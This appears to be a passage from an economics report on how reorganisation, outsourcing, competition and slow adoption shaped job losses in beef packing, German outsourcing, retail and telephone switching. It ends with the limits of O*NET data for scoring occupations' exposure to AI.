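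The most persuasive evidence is that ERP and intranets had opposite effects, because other theories predict something else. If technology mainly made it easier for units to coordinate, both should have moved decisions down. If it mainly let head office see more, both should have moved decisions up. If it simply automated workers' tasks, CAD/CAM should have left workers with less to decide. The argument depends on classifying the technologies correctly, and ERP also helps people in different parts of a company share information. But Bloom and colleagues need only assume that each technology affects one cost more than the other.

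Firms that already trusted their plant managers might have been more likely to buy ERP. To check, the team used distance from Walldorf, the German town where the market leader, SAP, has its headquarters. In continental Europe, a firm twice as far from Walldorf as another was about 24 per cent less likely to have ERP. Distance probably has little else to do with how a firm treats its plant managers. Firms nearer Walldorf gave plant managers more autonomy, but the resulting estimate of ERP's effect is imprecise and much larger than the one from the simple comparison.

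Bloom and colleagues calculated the effect of a 60 per cent rise in the use of each technology, roughly the gap in computing capital per hour worked between Europe and the United States. For CAD/CAM, the plant manager's span of control would grow by 0.4 per cent. A manager with ten direct reports would gain 0.04 of a person, too little to justify removing a layer. The figure is small partly because few firms in the sample used CAD/CAM. The study did not measure the number of layers or job losses.

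### Why large firms removed layers

The factory evidence supports Garicano's mechanism but does not show that it caused the flattening Rajan and Wulf found, because the evidence covers plants in the 2000s, while they studied the top of large firms in the 1980s and 1990s. Technology also does not always widen spans of control. Feigenbaum and Gross (2023) found in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* that mechanical switching of telephone calls at AT&T led to more managers with fewer workers each.

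Competition is a more likely explanation for the delayering at these firms. Bloom and colleagues note that Maria Guadalupe and Wulf, in their 2008 explanation, emphasised competition rather than technology. A firm that loses customers to new rivals has more reason to speed up its decisions or remove a tier of executives. The two causes can also work together, because competition gives a firm more reason to use the technology it already owns. Cabot Bank, for example, could have merged its clerks' jobs years before it did.

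Shareholders might have demanded the same cuts. Takeovers were common in the 1980s, so managers of large companies had reason to show that their overheads were low before a bidder offered to cut them. This explanation is hard to separate from competition, because new rivals reduce profits and low profits make shareholders impatient. If firms with secure markets and demanding owners also lost layers, competition could not be the whole cause.

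Fashion has the least direct evidence of the explanations, but it deserves some weight. Reengineering spread quickly in the same years, and Pacific Bell announced layoffs before it had finished its redesign. Winchester's managers had acted on an untested belief about costs 80 years earlier. A belief that modern firms are flat could likewise lead managers to cut layers, even if Klein is right that the trend was never general. Fashion would explain why firms with little in common cut layers at the same time, but not why some cut more than others. If fashion was the cause, firms would also be expected to put some of the layers back once they missed them. A forecaster could check this only with records of reporting lines that continue long after the cuts.

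## Work moved to other firms, or won by rivals organised differently

Winchester took over work contractors had organised inside its factory. In the late twentieth century many firms did the reverse and paid other companies for work their own employees had done. The work continues, sometimes with the same people in the same building, but the firm no longer employs anyone to do it.

Jobs can also end without the employer deciding to reorganise. A competitor that works differently takes the firm's customers, the firm closes, and all its jobs disappear. The American beef trade went through both changes within a few decades.

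### Butchers and boxed beef

American butchers once slaughtered cattle and cut up the meat. After the refrigerated railcar arrived in the 1880s, large packing companies took over much of the slaughtering and shipped carcasses in halves and quarters. They left the cutting to shops because meat cut up at the plant lost more weight on the journey (Hiemstra 1985, *Labor Relations, Technological and Structural Change in U.S. Beef Packing and Retailing*).

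Vacuum packing reduced this loss. In 1967 Iowa Beef Packers, later called IBP, opened a plant in Nebraska that slaughtered cattle, cut up the carcasses and shipped the pieces in cardboard boxes. Butchers in shops each worked alone at a bench, whereas IBP's cutters stood along tables, and later conveyor belts, and each did only part of the cutting. The campaign group Human Rights Watch describes the work as repeating the same cutting motion with the hand and arm.

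Supermarket chains had already moved some of the cutting to their own central meat plants, which they began to open in the early 1960s. More than 30 local unions accepted these plants on condition that they hired union members at supermarket butchers' pay. In 1974 the plants cut about a third of the beef entering shops and packers' boxes supplied about a quarter, but by 1977 the packers were ahead. The unions' condition covered only plants that the chains owned, so it did not help a butcher whose work went to a packer in Nebraska.

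The USDA Economic Research Service, the research arm of the US Department of Agriculture, gives three reasons for the packers' success. They could cut up meat at a lower cost per pound, they saved on transport, and they could send each part of the animal to the buyer who valued it most. Its figures show how fast boxed beef spread and what happened to pay in packing plants, including those that handled pork:

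| Year | Cut-up beef as a share of cattle plants' shipments | Average hourly pay | Pay in 1992 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 15.5% | $4.51 | about $15.10 |
| 1982 | 39.5% | $9.06 | about $13.10 |
| 1992 | 56.2% | $8.56 | $8.56 |

The last column uses the consumer price index, which probably overstates inflation, so the real fall in pay was somewhat smaller, though still large. According to Human Rights Watch, packing workers' pay first fell below the US manufacturing average in 1983 and was 24 per cent below it by 2002.

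When supermarket chains opened their first central plants, packing workers earned more than supermarket butchers, Hiemstra notes, so lower wages were not the original reason for cutting meat in packing plants. Packing workers later earned less. In 1979 the top union rates for experienced supermarket meat cutters in twelve large cities ranged from $8.78 to $10.59 an hour, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. From 1982 unionised packing companies pressed to cut their base wage from $10.69 to $8.25, the rate that non-union plants offered. Union membership in the meat industry fell from 46 per cent in 1980 to 21 per cent in 1987. The defeat of the unions therefore explains much of the fall in pay. The division of the butcher's work into simple tasks may have contributed, since it made strikers easier to replace.

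The number of retail butchers fell later and less clearly than one would expect from the spread of boxed beef. The Bureau counted 206,000 retail meat cutters in 1970, 224,000 in 1979, 178,000 in 1981 and 198,000 in 1982. These figures vary too much to show when a decline began. Some butchers stayed in their jobs but did less cutting. Hiemstra reports that as more meat arrived packed, stores increasingly paid meat cutters to stock shelves and serve as clerks. A survey would probably still have counted them as meat cutters.

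Stores also still needed butchers to cut boxed beef into portions. In 1989, the Los Angeles Times' *Supermarket Butchers Face Sharp Cuts--in Work Force* estimated that 150,000 skilled butchers remained in supermarkets. Packing plants could have cut the portions more cheaply, but vacuum-packed meat turned purple, and shoppers bought less of it. The article predicted that the plants would solve this problem and eliminate more than half of the remaining jobs.

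In 1997 Walmart introduced *case-ready* beef, which arrives at the store cut and packed for the counter, and by 2001 it had it in all its supercentres, according to the trade publication Supermarket News. The Bureau of Labor Statistics then expected butchers' jobs to fall by more than 12 per cent by 2008, while supermarket employment as a whole rose by about 6 per cent. It attributed the expected fall to the shift of cutting to packing plants and the growth of case-ready meat.

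Packing plants took on much of the cutting once done in shops, but they did not gain the jobs that shops lost. Employment in meat packing fell from 170,500 in 1967 to 135,300 in 1981. Overhead rails moved carcasses between workers, power tools replaced hand tools, and the output of red meat per hour of work rose from 62 pounds in 1950 to 172 pounds in 1981. So the beef trade lost jobs to automation and reorganisation at the same time, and the two effects can't be separated in the employment totals. Changes in demand also complicate the count. Beef consumption grew until the late 1970s, but the Los Angeles Times reported that beef's share of supermarket sales had halved in the decade to 1989.

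### Cleaners, guards and canteen staff in Germany

Boxed beef moved butchers' work to another firm and also changed the work itself. To isolate the effect of a change of employer, economists need jobs that otherwise stay the same. Goldschmidt and Schmieder (2016), in *The Rise of Domestic Outsourcing*, found about 1,000 such cases in German social security records, which identify each worker's employer, occupation and pay.

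The study covered food, cleaning, security and logistics work. In 1975 about 82 per cent of shops with more than 100 workers employed at least one cleaner, but by 2009 about 20 per cent did. Contractors presumably took over the cleaning. The share of cleaners who worked for cleaning firms rose from about 10 per cent in 1975 to almost 40 per cent in 2008.

The carmaker Daimler moved several of its canteens into a separate company in 2005 and later sold parts of it to catering firms. Most of the staff stayed in the same canteens. To find similar cases, Goldschmidt and Schmieder searched employment records for groups of at least ten people who left one workplace together and appeared the next year at a catering, cleaning, security or logistics firm. The old workplace had to have at least 50 employees and stay open without shrinking by more than half, and the group had to be less than 30 per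 cent of the workplace's staff. These rules excluded closures and most mass layoffs. The old workplaces did not usually hire replacements.

Each outsourced worker was then matched with someone in the same industry and occupation, with a similar wage history and length of service, at a workplace of similar size. The two groups' wages moved together before the outsourcing. Within three years, the outsourced workers earned about 10 per cent less than the others, and the gap remained ten years later. Their pay had stayed roughly flat while the others' rose. They worked about as many days a year as before, so the loss came from lower pay, not unemployment.

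A workplace that paid its other staff 10 per cent above the going rate paid its cleaners, guards, drivers and canteen workers about 8 per cent above it. Losing this premium accounts for the whole fall in outsourced workers' wages. High-paying employers and those with union agreements were also more likely to outsource. An employer could therefore save money by outsourcing even if the cleaning took as long as before, and no measure of time per task would show that saving.

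The estimate covers only these group transfers, which are a small share of all outsourcing. It excludes workers whom a firm dismissed and replaced with a contractor's staff, and those workers may have lost much more than 10 per cent. The jobs were also low-paid, so the result may not hold for accountants or programmers. Even so, Goldschmidt and Schmieder calculate that outsourcing of cleaning, security and logistics accounts for about 9 per cent of the rise in German wage inequality since the 1980s.

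### New shops and new meat packers

A firm can lose work to a rival without having changed anything itself. Such a shift can raise productivity and cut jobs, as in an invented town that has ten shops with ten assistants each. Five shops sell $80,000 of goods a year per assistant and the other five sell $120,000, so the town's sales are $10 million. A superstore opens with 25 assistants, who sell $160,000 each, and takes all the customers of the five weaker shops, which close.

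The town still buys $10 million of goods, but from 75 assistants instead of 100, so sales per assistant have risen by a third, from $100,000 to about $133,000. The five surviving shops work as they did before and are no more productive, so the whole increase comes from the superstore's arrival and the closures.

Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan (2006), in *Market Selection, Reallocation, and Restructuring in the U.S. Retail Trade Sector*, used records of individual shops to trace the sources of labour productivity growth in American retailing in the 1990s. Virtually all of the growth came from productive new shops displacing much less productive ones that closed. Improvements inside existing shops contributed almost nothing overall. A forecaster who had studied how existing shops could use new technology would have missed nearly all of the change.

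*The Link Between Aggregate and Micro Productivity Growth*, an earlier paper by Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan, found that much of the movement between shops took place within firms, so rival companies were not always responsible. A chain that closes an old shop and opens a bigger one across town has reorganised, even though the old shop's staff see only a closure. Measured productivity can also rise because someone else does part of the work, as at self-service petrol stations. A new supermarket that buys boxed beef, for example, does not count the packer's meat cutters among its staff.

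Meat packing is a clearer example of rivals displacing established firms. Armour, Swift, Cudahy and Wilson had long dominated the trade. They worked under *master agreements*, in which the first contract between a union and a packer became the pattern for the others. New companies such as IBP entered from the 1950s, built single-storey plants near the cattle feedlots of the Great Plains and stayed out of these agreements.

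The older firms could have copied them, but it would have cost them more. An established packer that closed a city plant and built one in the country owed its workers severance pay, retraining and the right to transfer, obligations a new company didn't have. The older firms also had little reason to hurry, because people were eating more beef each year and demand was growing enough for all the firms. Hiemstra thinks they kept to the master agreements after doing so had stopped being profitable. They rapidly lost market share in the late 1970s and early 1980s.

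Some firms tried to adapt. In 1959 Armour announced that it would work with the unions to help the staff of about 20 older plants it was closing. The closures affected some 13,000 workers. A joint committee arranged transfers, retraining and help finding new jobs, but the committee itself reported that the displaced workers were "less well off than they were before".

According to the USDA Economic Research Service, the Great Plains' share of US cattle slaughter rose from 27 per cent in 1963 to 68 per cent in 1992. Over the same period, the Corn Belt's share fell from 42 to 17 per cent (the Corn Belt is the farming states around Iowa and Illinois). A packing worker in Chicago could therefore lose a job even though the country was slaughtering more cattle and workers elsewhere were doing much the same tasks.

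### How these losses appear in the statistics

Occupational counts classify people by the work they do, not by who employs them. When a German bank's cook moves to a catering company, the bank loses the role but the number of cooks stays the same. Cleaning, security and logistics workers made up a roughly constant share of the West German workforce over three decades, although many had changed employers or taken jobs with contractors that would once have been with shops and factories. In the United States, by contrast, the count of retail meat cutters fell when boxed beef moved cutting to packing plants, because the count excludes workers there. Americans were still buying cut beef.

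The number of jobs lost also depends on whether one counts a firm, an occupation or the whole economy:

| Event | At the old employer | In the occupation | In all paid work |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bank hands its canteen to a caterer | All the canteen roles go | No change | No change |
| A supermarket switches to boxed beef | Butchers' roles go, perhaps slowly | Fewer retail meat cutters, more cutting jobs in plants | Probably a net loss |
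| The invented superstore opens | Five shops lose all 50 jobs | A net loss of 25 shop assistants | A net loss of 25, unless new jobs appear elsewhere |

If the work moves to a firm abroad, as in the offshoring that the economist Alan Blinder tried to forecast, the occupation shrinks at home as well.

Closures are easy to mistake for falling demand. The owners of the five failed shops would correctly say that they had run out of customers, and only the town's total sales show that people were still buying as much as before. Bessen lists boarding-house keepers, an occupation that vanished after 1950, as a case of falling demand. But people still needed somewhere to live, and at least some of them must have moved to flats and motels, which were organised differently. Some of the 32 occupations whose loss is attributed to falling demand in press reports may therefore have lost their work to rivals.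 A company built around AI could displace an older competitor in the same way, and the older firm's records would show only a loss of sales.

Outsourcing can also be mistaken for automation. Many studies find that employment has grown more slowly in routine jobs, and economists often attribute this to computers. Bessen notes that routine work may be easier to outsource or send abroad, and that a specialist contractor may need fewer people to do it. He adds that the share of routine work began to fall well before most firms had computers.

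Industry figures show some movement of jobs between firms that occupational figures miss. When a factory outsources its guards, manufacturing appears to lose jobs and services appear to gain them. Giuseppe Berlingieri, cited by Goldschmidt and Schmieder, argues that outsourcing of professional and business services explains about 14 per cent of the growth in US service employment.

Combining industry and occupation codes works well for cleaners, whose job has changed little, but less well for office jobs with high AI exposure scores. In Germany, a growing share of accountants, telephone operators and IT staff also worked for contractors. But the number of accountants and telephone operators was falling, the number of IT staff was rising, and new technology may have changed the work in all three occupations. Goldschmidt and Schmieder therefore left these occupations out of their main analysis.

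## Why reorganisation can take decades: telephone operators and electric factories

Employers often reorganise long after they could have, as Cabot Bank and many owners of buildings with elevators did. Telephone operators are a more extreme case. Connecting calls was almost their whole job. An inventor devised a machine for it in 1889, but some American telephone exchanges still used operators to connect calls in the 1970s.

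In a manual exchange, every subscriber's line ended at a switchboard, and an operator connected two subscribers by plugging in a wire. In large exchanges, an "A" operator answered the caller and might connect 200 to 300 calls an hour at busy times. She passed most of them to a "B" operator, who rang the other subscriber and might handle 800 to 1,000 an hour. The A operator also timed calls and wrote billing tickets, and other operators dealt with long-distance calls and enquiries.

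Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, invented *mechanical switching*, allegedly to bypass the local operator, who was married to a competitor and was diverting his calls. In the dial system that grew out of his invention, turning the dial sent electrical pulses that moved switches at the exchange until the two lines met. The machine made the connection, but callers took over a small part of the operator's work by entering the number instead of saying it.

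AT&T owned the regional companies of the Bell System, which served most American telephones. By the 1920s it was the country's largest employer, and operators made up more than half of its workforce. AT&T tested automatic equipment in the early 1900s and found no real saving. In 1917 its engineers began to recommend it for large cities, where they expected to need 70 to 80 per cent fewer operators. AT&T's first dial telephones entered service in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919. Dial service reached 32 per cent of Bell telephones by 1930 and 60 per cent by 1940, but the last manual exchange, on Santa Catalina Island in California, did not close until June 1978.

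### What depended on the switchboard

In a 2024 study of AT&T in *Management Science*, Feigenbaum and Gross attribute the early delay partly to how many other activities depended on switching. In cities with several exchanges, for example, callers gave the operator an exchange name and a four-digit number, but a dial with ten digits could not transmit a name. AT&T eventually put letters beside the digits so that callers could dial a three-character code for the exchange. Dial service might not have been possible without this change.

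The company also had to issue new telephones, numbers and directories. It used demonstrations and announcements in newspapers, on the radio and in cinemas to teach customers to dial, and some resented having to dial for themselves. Each exchange needed new equipment and wiring, and sometimes a new building. Operators had timed calls and helped callers in difficulty, so the exchange had to find other ways to do both.

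Prices were another obstacle. Operators' wages were the main cost that rose with the number of calls, and AT&T's prices reflected this. Machines replaced much of the wage bill with a large upfront investment, so the company needed new accounting. It also needed regulators' approval to change its prices. Newspapers reported the job losses at each exchange, and Congress eventually held hearings at which AT&T executives faced the operators' union.

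Most of what delayed the machines lay in other departments and in customers' habits, so a forecaster could have listed the operator's tasks perfectly and still missed it. Feigenbaum and Gross reject the idea that the operator's other tasks, such as writing billing tickets, were the main difficulty, because telephone companies gave those tasks to other workers when they installed the machines.

Economists call two changes *complementary* if making one raises the value of making the other. Feigenbaum and Gross model this with a firm in which every activity, such as billing, needs its own task and the shared task of switching. Automating either task saves α/2 of the activity's cost. If people do both tasks or machines do both, the firm saves a further β, because the two tasks fit together. The example in the last column sets α at 0.2 and β at 0.15.

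| What the firm automates | Cost of each activity | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 − β | 0.85 |
| Switching only | 1 − α/2 | 0.90 |
| Switching and the tasks that depend on it | 1 − α − β | 0.65 |

In the example, automating switching alone raises costs whenever β is larger than α/2, even though the machine is cheaper than an operator at that task. Automating everything makes the firm cheapest to run but needs the largest investment, so it pays only if the machines save enough and the market is big enough.

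The model assumes the benefit of a good fit instead of measuring it. AT&T also did not automate everything connected to the switchboard, since much of the work was redesigning things such as directories and prices. But the model does explain why a firm might know about a cheaper machine for decades and have good reason not to buy it.

An alternative possible explanation for the slow change is that AT&T was a regulated monopoly, and a company with few competitors has less reason to cut costs. Feigenbaum and Gross answer that regulators let AT&T earn a return on its capital, which encouraged it to buy equipment, and that newspapers reported price rises when dial service arrived. They also note that Britain opened its first automatic exchange in 1912 and closed its last manual one in 1976, while Australia took from 1912 to 1991. These comparisons show that American regulation was not the cause.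 But state-owned postal services ran the telephones in both countries, so a lack of competition could still have slowed automation in all three.

### Why small towns kept their operators

Most of the delay came after AT&T had solved these problems, and Feigenbaum and Gross attribute it to the size of local markets. A network with Q subscribers has Q(Q − 1)/2 possible connections, so 1,000 subscribers can be connected in about half a million ways and 45,000 in more than a billion. Operators in big cities had to reach more positions on the switchboard, learn more exchange names and pass calls through more hands. If the cost of manual service rises with the number of possible connections, a town with a tenth of a city's subscribers saves about a hundredth as much by installing mechanical switching.

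The pattern of adoption fits this account. Among the 50 largest cities in the sample, 98 per cent had at least some dial service by 1940. The share was 79 per cent for the next 50, 31 per cent for those ranked 101 to 500, and 7 per cent for the rest. The employment rate of young women, a rough guide to how hard it was to hire operators, did not predict which cities adopted dial first.

The formula probably exaggerates the difference between large and small towns, since subscribers call only a few of the people they could call. National figures also don't show labour per call rising before the machines came. The telephone industry had 15.5 employees per million calls in 1902 and 12.0 in 1917, though these totals include repair staff and could hide worsening conditions in the largest cities. Some of the first buyers of Strowger's system were independent companies with small rural exchanges,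 which had trouble staffing a switchboard day and night. A small town could therefore have a good reason to automate, but one that made little difference to AT&T's costs.

### What changed in a city

To find out what happened when a city changed to dial service, Feigenbaum and Gross searched more than 26,000 newspaper pages for the dates of these changes. They matched the dates to the full census returns from 1910 to 1940 and compared cities before and after the change with cities that had not yet changed. The main sample has 2,846 cities with up to 100,000 people in 1920, of which 261 changed before the 1940 census.

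| Telephone workers in the city | Change after dial service began |
|---|---|
| All workers | −23% |
| Operators (women) | −36% |
| Operators aged 16 to 25 | −41% |
| Operators aged 26 and over | −28% |
| Clerks (women) | +11% |
| Electricians (men) | −10% |
| Electrical engineers (men) | +14% |
| Mechanics (men) | +7% |
| Managers | +9% |

The study's text gives larger falls than the table, of nearly 50 per cent for operators and 30 per cent for all workers, because it treats estimates in logarithms as percentages. The table converts them. Companies still needed some operators for long-distance calls, enquiries and emergencies, and the older and more experienced women tended to keep these jobs. Other occupations gained very few jobs. A typical city in the sample had fewer than 20 telephone workers, so a 9 per cent rise in managers was less than one post.

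The number of workers per manager fell by almost 13, from an average of roughly 22. Operators had been easy to supervise because one senior operator could watch a whole row of them at the switchboard, while the remaining staff did more varied work. The technology reduced the number of workers per manager by removing people at the bottom of the hierarchy, whereas the problem-solving model of management concerns how often workers ask for help.

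### What happened to the operators

A companion study, *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024), followed the women who lost these jobs and the younger women who would have taken them later. Women are hard to trace through old censuses because most changed their surname when they married, so the team used family trees that genealogists had built on the website FamilySearch to follow about 27,500 operators from one census to the next. They compared each operator with working women of similar age and background in the same neighbourhood, both in cities that had changed to dial service and in cities that had not.

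Ten years later, women whose city had changed were 8 percentage points, or about a third, less likely to be telephone operators than they would otherwise have been. The effect looks modest partly because many operators would have left anyway. AT&T's internal records show annual turnover of up to 40 per cent.

Career operators lost more. Operators aged 26 or over in cities with dial service were about 7 percentage points less likely to have any job a decade later than those in cities without it. Among women of all ages who were still working, those from cities with dial service were 10 points more likely to have moved to a lower-paying occupation. Few found another job at the telephone company, where most of the new technical posts went to men.

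A 1933 government survey covered 78 displaced operators in two cities. A year after they lost their jobs, the telephone company had taken back 18 of them and 33 had jobs in other industries. More than a third were in neither group. Many of those who found work had been unemployed for a time and earned less than before.

Young women who reached working age after the change did better. Telephone operator had been one of the most common jobs for women under 20. After the change, the share of working women aged 16 to 25 who were operators fell by 1.5 percentage points. This and the following figures are for white women born in the United States, who made up almost all operators. The share in restaurant work rose by 0.8 points and the share who were typists or secretaries rose by 0.5 points. Together, these increases offset most of the loss. The youngest women more often went into restaurants,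 where pay was lower, while those in their early twenties more often went into offices.

Feigenbaum and Gross found no clear change in the proportion of young women who had a job. They estimate a rise of 0.03 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 0.8 points either way. The lost operator jobs were equal to about 0.7 per cent of all young women, so the employment rate alone can't show whether other jobs replaced all of them or only some. The growth in particular occupations is better evidence that other jobs replaced them, especially since most of the new secretarial jobs were in local industries that had not employed secretaries before. The study also found no clear fall in wages, though it could not rule out a fall of 10 per cent.

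The recovery also depended on the local economy. Young women's employment did fall after the change in cities that relied heavily on manufacturing, which mostly hired men, and in cities hit hardest by the Great Depression. To forecast young women's employment, someone who had predicted the loss of operators' jobs would also have needed to know which other employers were hiring.

### Electric motors in factories

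Factories also took decades to benefit from electricity, although their owners did not have to teach the public anything or ask regulators to approve their prices. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a long overhead shaft, and belts carried the power down to the machines. Each machine had to stand where a belt could reach it, and the shaft kept turning even if only one machine was in use. Builders often gave factories several floors to keep the machines near the engine.

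At first, many factory owners replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. Others gave each group of machines its own motor and a shorter shaft. Separate motors for each machine became common only later. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) traces this transition from 1880 to 1930. Devine finds that electricity reduced the energy needed to drive machinery, but that the larger gain came from producing more with the same equipment and labour.

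With a separate motor for each machine, managers could arrange machines in the order of the work, spread them over one floor and stop one without stopping the rest. The overhead shafts disappeared, and so did the tasks of oiling them and mending the belts.

The economist Paul David made the case of electric factories famous in a 1990 article, *The Dynamo and the Computer*, in which he tried to explain why computers had not yet done much for measured productivity. According to History News Network, he argued that an observer in 1900 would have found little evidence that electricity was making business more efficient, although New York and London had had generating stations since 1881. Electric motors then supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in factories, according to *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, an essay on David's work. The share had reached 80 per cent by 1930,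 according to *Gains from factory electrification* (2025), a study of manufacturers in North Carolina.

Manufacturing productivity rose very quickly in the 1920s, about four decades after the first power stations. Redesigned factories were probably only part of the reason. The BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* mentions that mains power had become cheaper and more reliable, and that new limits on immigration had made workers more expensive. It also suggests that the change took so long because owners did not want to scrap equipment that still worked, and may have struggled to imagine a factory without it.

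The evidence is also less direct than for telephones. *Gains from factory electrification* explains that the effects of electricity on individual factories and their workers are difficult to measure because the original returns from the Census of Manufacturing have been lost. The national totals show when productivity rose, but not how much of the rise came from plants that had changed their layout. Some economists have doubted that electricity and computers have much in common, and David later defended the comparison with further evidence in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution*.

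### Complementarity and the productivity J-curve

Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2002) used data on individual large American companies to test whether computers, reorganised work, and new products and services each made the others more valuable. The three tended to go together, and the benefits of computers were greater in firms that had also reorganised. They concluded that firms "do not simply plug in computers" and become more efficient. Good managers may be more likely both to buy computers and to reorganise well, so these associations do not prove that one change made the other more valuable. But together with the histories of AT&T and the electric factory, they make it likely.

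Reorganisation also costs money before it brings any benefit, so measured productivity can fall at first. Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each make one unit a week. For a year, ten of them stop making units to redesign the process and train the others. The firm makes 90 units a week, so its measured output per worker falls to 0.9. When the ten return, the firm makes 120 units a week with the new process, or 1.2 per worker.

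The redesign was a useful investment, but statisticians usually count only the 90 units as output. Productivity therefore seems to fall by a tenth and then rise by a third, although the lasting gain is a fifth. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) called this pattern the *productivity J-curve*, after the shape of the line on a graph. It would help explain why a major technology can seem useless or even harmful for years before productivity rises.

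Low productivity is not evidence of a later rise, because a useless technology would also lower measured productivity. Many reengineering projects in the 1990s cost money and never produced the promised gains. To tell whether low productivity reflects investment or failure, a forecaster needs evidence about the redesign itself, such as new layouts, retrained staff or merged departments.

How long a technology takes to adopt depends less on how well it performs one task than on how many other things have to change with it. Feigenbaum and Gross mention hybrid seed corn, which farmers adopted quickly where it suited local conditions because they did not have to change their methods dramatically. Vaccines and antibiotics also spread fast without much change to medical practice. By contrast, when the US tax authority began to process returns by computer in the 1960s, it needed a new system for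 identifying taxpayers and had to move work from its branches to central offices.

### When the jobs went

Employment of telephone operators kept growing for about four decades after Strowger's invention. The companion study gives census totals for operators at telephone companies and for those who ran private switchboards in places such as hotels and hospitals:

| Year | Operators in the telephone industry | Operators in other industries | Bell telephones on dial |
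|---|---|---|---|
| 1910 | 73,000 | 2,400 | none |
| 1920 | 134,600 | 5,700 | very few |
| 1930 | 182,000 | 22,800 | 32% |
| 1940 | 152,700 | 41,200 | 60% |

Even in the 1930s, as dial service spread from a third of Bell telephones to well over half, the total number of operators fell by only about 5 per cent, because growth in private switchboards made up for much of the loss at telephone companies. The fall was much larger for new entrants. The number of young, white, American-born women working as operators at telephone companies fell by roughly 60 per cent, from about 108,000 to 42,000.

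Locally, the change was sudden. Telephone companies spent two or three years preparing an exchange, then cut the wires to the old switchboard and connected the new machines in a few minutes. Lawrence, Massachusetts, changed to dial service in December 1924, but Lowell, a similar manufacturing town ten miles away, did not change until March 1939. Operators in both towns did the same work with the same equipment, and a machine that could replace most of them was already in use elsewhere. Lowell's operators kept their switchboard 14 years longer, although an exposure score would have been identical in both towns.

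Local employment trends would have misled a forecaster just as badly, and the error would have been largest just before a city switched to the machines. The number of young operators was generally rising at that point, because the growing demand for calls that made the machines worthwhile also required more operators. Exchanges also hired temporary operators while they prepared for the switch.

In 1917, AT&T's engineers expected to need 70 to 80 per cent fewer operators in large cities. They had assessed the machine's abilities well, but the average fall in the smaller cities of the main sample was about half as large, and some cities did not get the machine for another half-century. The size of a town, the growth in its telephone traffic and the local company's applications for regulatory approval were better guides to the timing. The applications would have given the operators in Lowell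 perhaps two or three years' notice.

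## What the O*NET data leave out

An occupation's exposure score would have been the same in Lawrence and Lowell because the data behind it describe occupations, not places or employers. Putka, Voss and Lewis (2026), in *Indexing the Impact of AI within the O*NET System*, reviewed 19 studies that try to measure AI's effect on work across the economy. Of these, 16 used O*NET, so its weaknesses affect most of the field.

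More recent surveys and more careful labels could correct some of these weaknesses, but others would remain even if every entry were accurate, because O*NET does not collect the facts that determine whether an employer can reorganise the work.

### Who fills in O*NET

O*NET replaced the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, whose 1991 edition described more than 12,000 job titles. Trained analysts visited workplaces to interview and watch workers for the dictionary, according to the National Academies. O*NET relies mostly on questionnaires. Its survey team starts from a commercial list of about 18 million US workplaces, picks those likely to employ people in a given occupation, and samples workers within them. A contact person at each workplace hands out the forms, and the team does not approach the workers directly.

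Each worker receives a general questionnaire and a list of the occupation's tasks. Workers mark which tasks are part of their job, then rate how important each of those is and how often it comes up, on a scale that ends at "hourly or more". They can also write in tasks that the list lacks. Staff use these suggestions to draft new tasks, which other workers rate in later surveys (Klein, Pontikes and colleagues, 2025, _Identification of Emerging Tasks in the O*NET System_). A new way of working can therefore take several years to appear in the ratings.

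O*NET's samples are small. The survey team aims for 20 completed copies of each of three general questionnaires but may stop recruiting at 15, so as few as 45 workers can be enough to rate an occupation's tasks. Meisenbacher, Nestorov and Norlander (2025), in *Extracting O*NET Features from the NLx Corpus*, put the average at 71 observations per occupation.

For about a quarter of occupations, the team has asked experts instead of workers, often because the workers are hard to find. An expert needs at least a year in the occupation and five years' experience as a worker, trainer or supervisor, and usually comes from a professional association's list. According to O*NET's documentation, the experts' share is expected to reach 40 per cent of occupations by February 2027, because employers and workers have become less willing to respond. Experts may know an occupation well in general but miss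 how a few unusual employers have changed it.

Analysts, rather than workers, rate the abilities and skills that each occupation needs. The National Research Council's *A Database for a Changing Economy* (2010) reports an expert panel's finding that the analysts worked from written summaries, without meeting or watching anyone who did the job. Some of the scales were also confusing. The example near the top of the scale for understanding speech was following a lecture on advanced physics, which tests knowledge of physics as much as comprehension. Scores such as Felten's depend on these ratings because they start from abilities instead of tasks.

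### How often the entries change

O*NET (2026) counts updates to all 923 occupations in 2025, but the total includes any change to an entry, such as new job titles taken from advertisements. The schedule in O*NET's *Office of Management and Budget Clearance* shows that workers and experts supplied new data for only 78 occupations in the August 2025 release, and for about 100 in most years since 2007. The August 2026 release had new data for 208, according to *What's New?* (2026). Workers and experts have now supplied data for 912 occupations. Resurveying them all would take about nine years at 100 occupations a year, or a little over four at 208.

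The O*NET survey team gives some occupations priority. In 2010 it aimed to update an entry every five years if the occupation was, for example, large, growing fast or linked to new technology, and it had no target for the rest. Small, shrinking occupations could therefore wait longest, although forecasters of job losses would most want to know how the work in them was changing. Motion picture projectionists lost work when one person took charge of several projectors, and the schedule lists them among the occupations that workers and experts will not update at all.

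### Errors that better data could correct

The oldest survey data in version 29.1 of O*NET date from 2006, according to Meisenbacher and colleagues. It is hard to know how much this matters. In *Execution and Evaluation*, Gan (2026) used AI models to rate how far each O*NET task consists of producing something rather than judging whether it is right. Gan then repeated the ratings on a 2026 release, and the two sets of scores correlated at 0.996. Either the content of American jobs had hardly changed between the releases, or the database had recorded little of the change.

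The weights are a larger source of error, because O*NET records how often workers do a task but not how long it takes. Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work*, convert the frequency answers into occurrences per year, so "daily" becomes 260 and "hourly or more" becomes 2,080. They assume every occurrence of every task in an occupation takes the same time.

Suppose one of Ford's accounts payable clerks did only two tasks, comparing documents at least once an hour and investigating a mismatch once a day. Bouquet and Sheffi's method would give comparing documents 89 per cent of the weight and investigating 11 per cent. If the daily investigation took five of the clerk's eight hours, its true share would be 63 per cent. They acknowledge that their method may give too little weight to rare but long tasks. They also find that the median occupation has 19 tasks and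 that the top three take up about 31 per cent of the work on average, so a wrong duration for one of these can noticeably change an occupation's score.

### One profile for many different jobs

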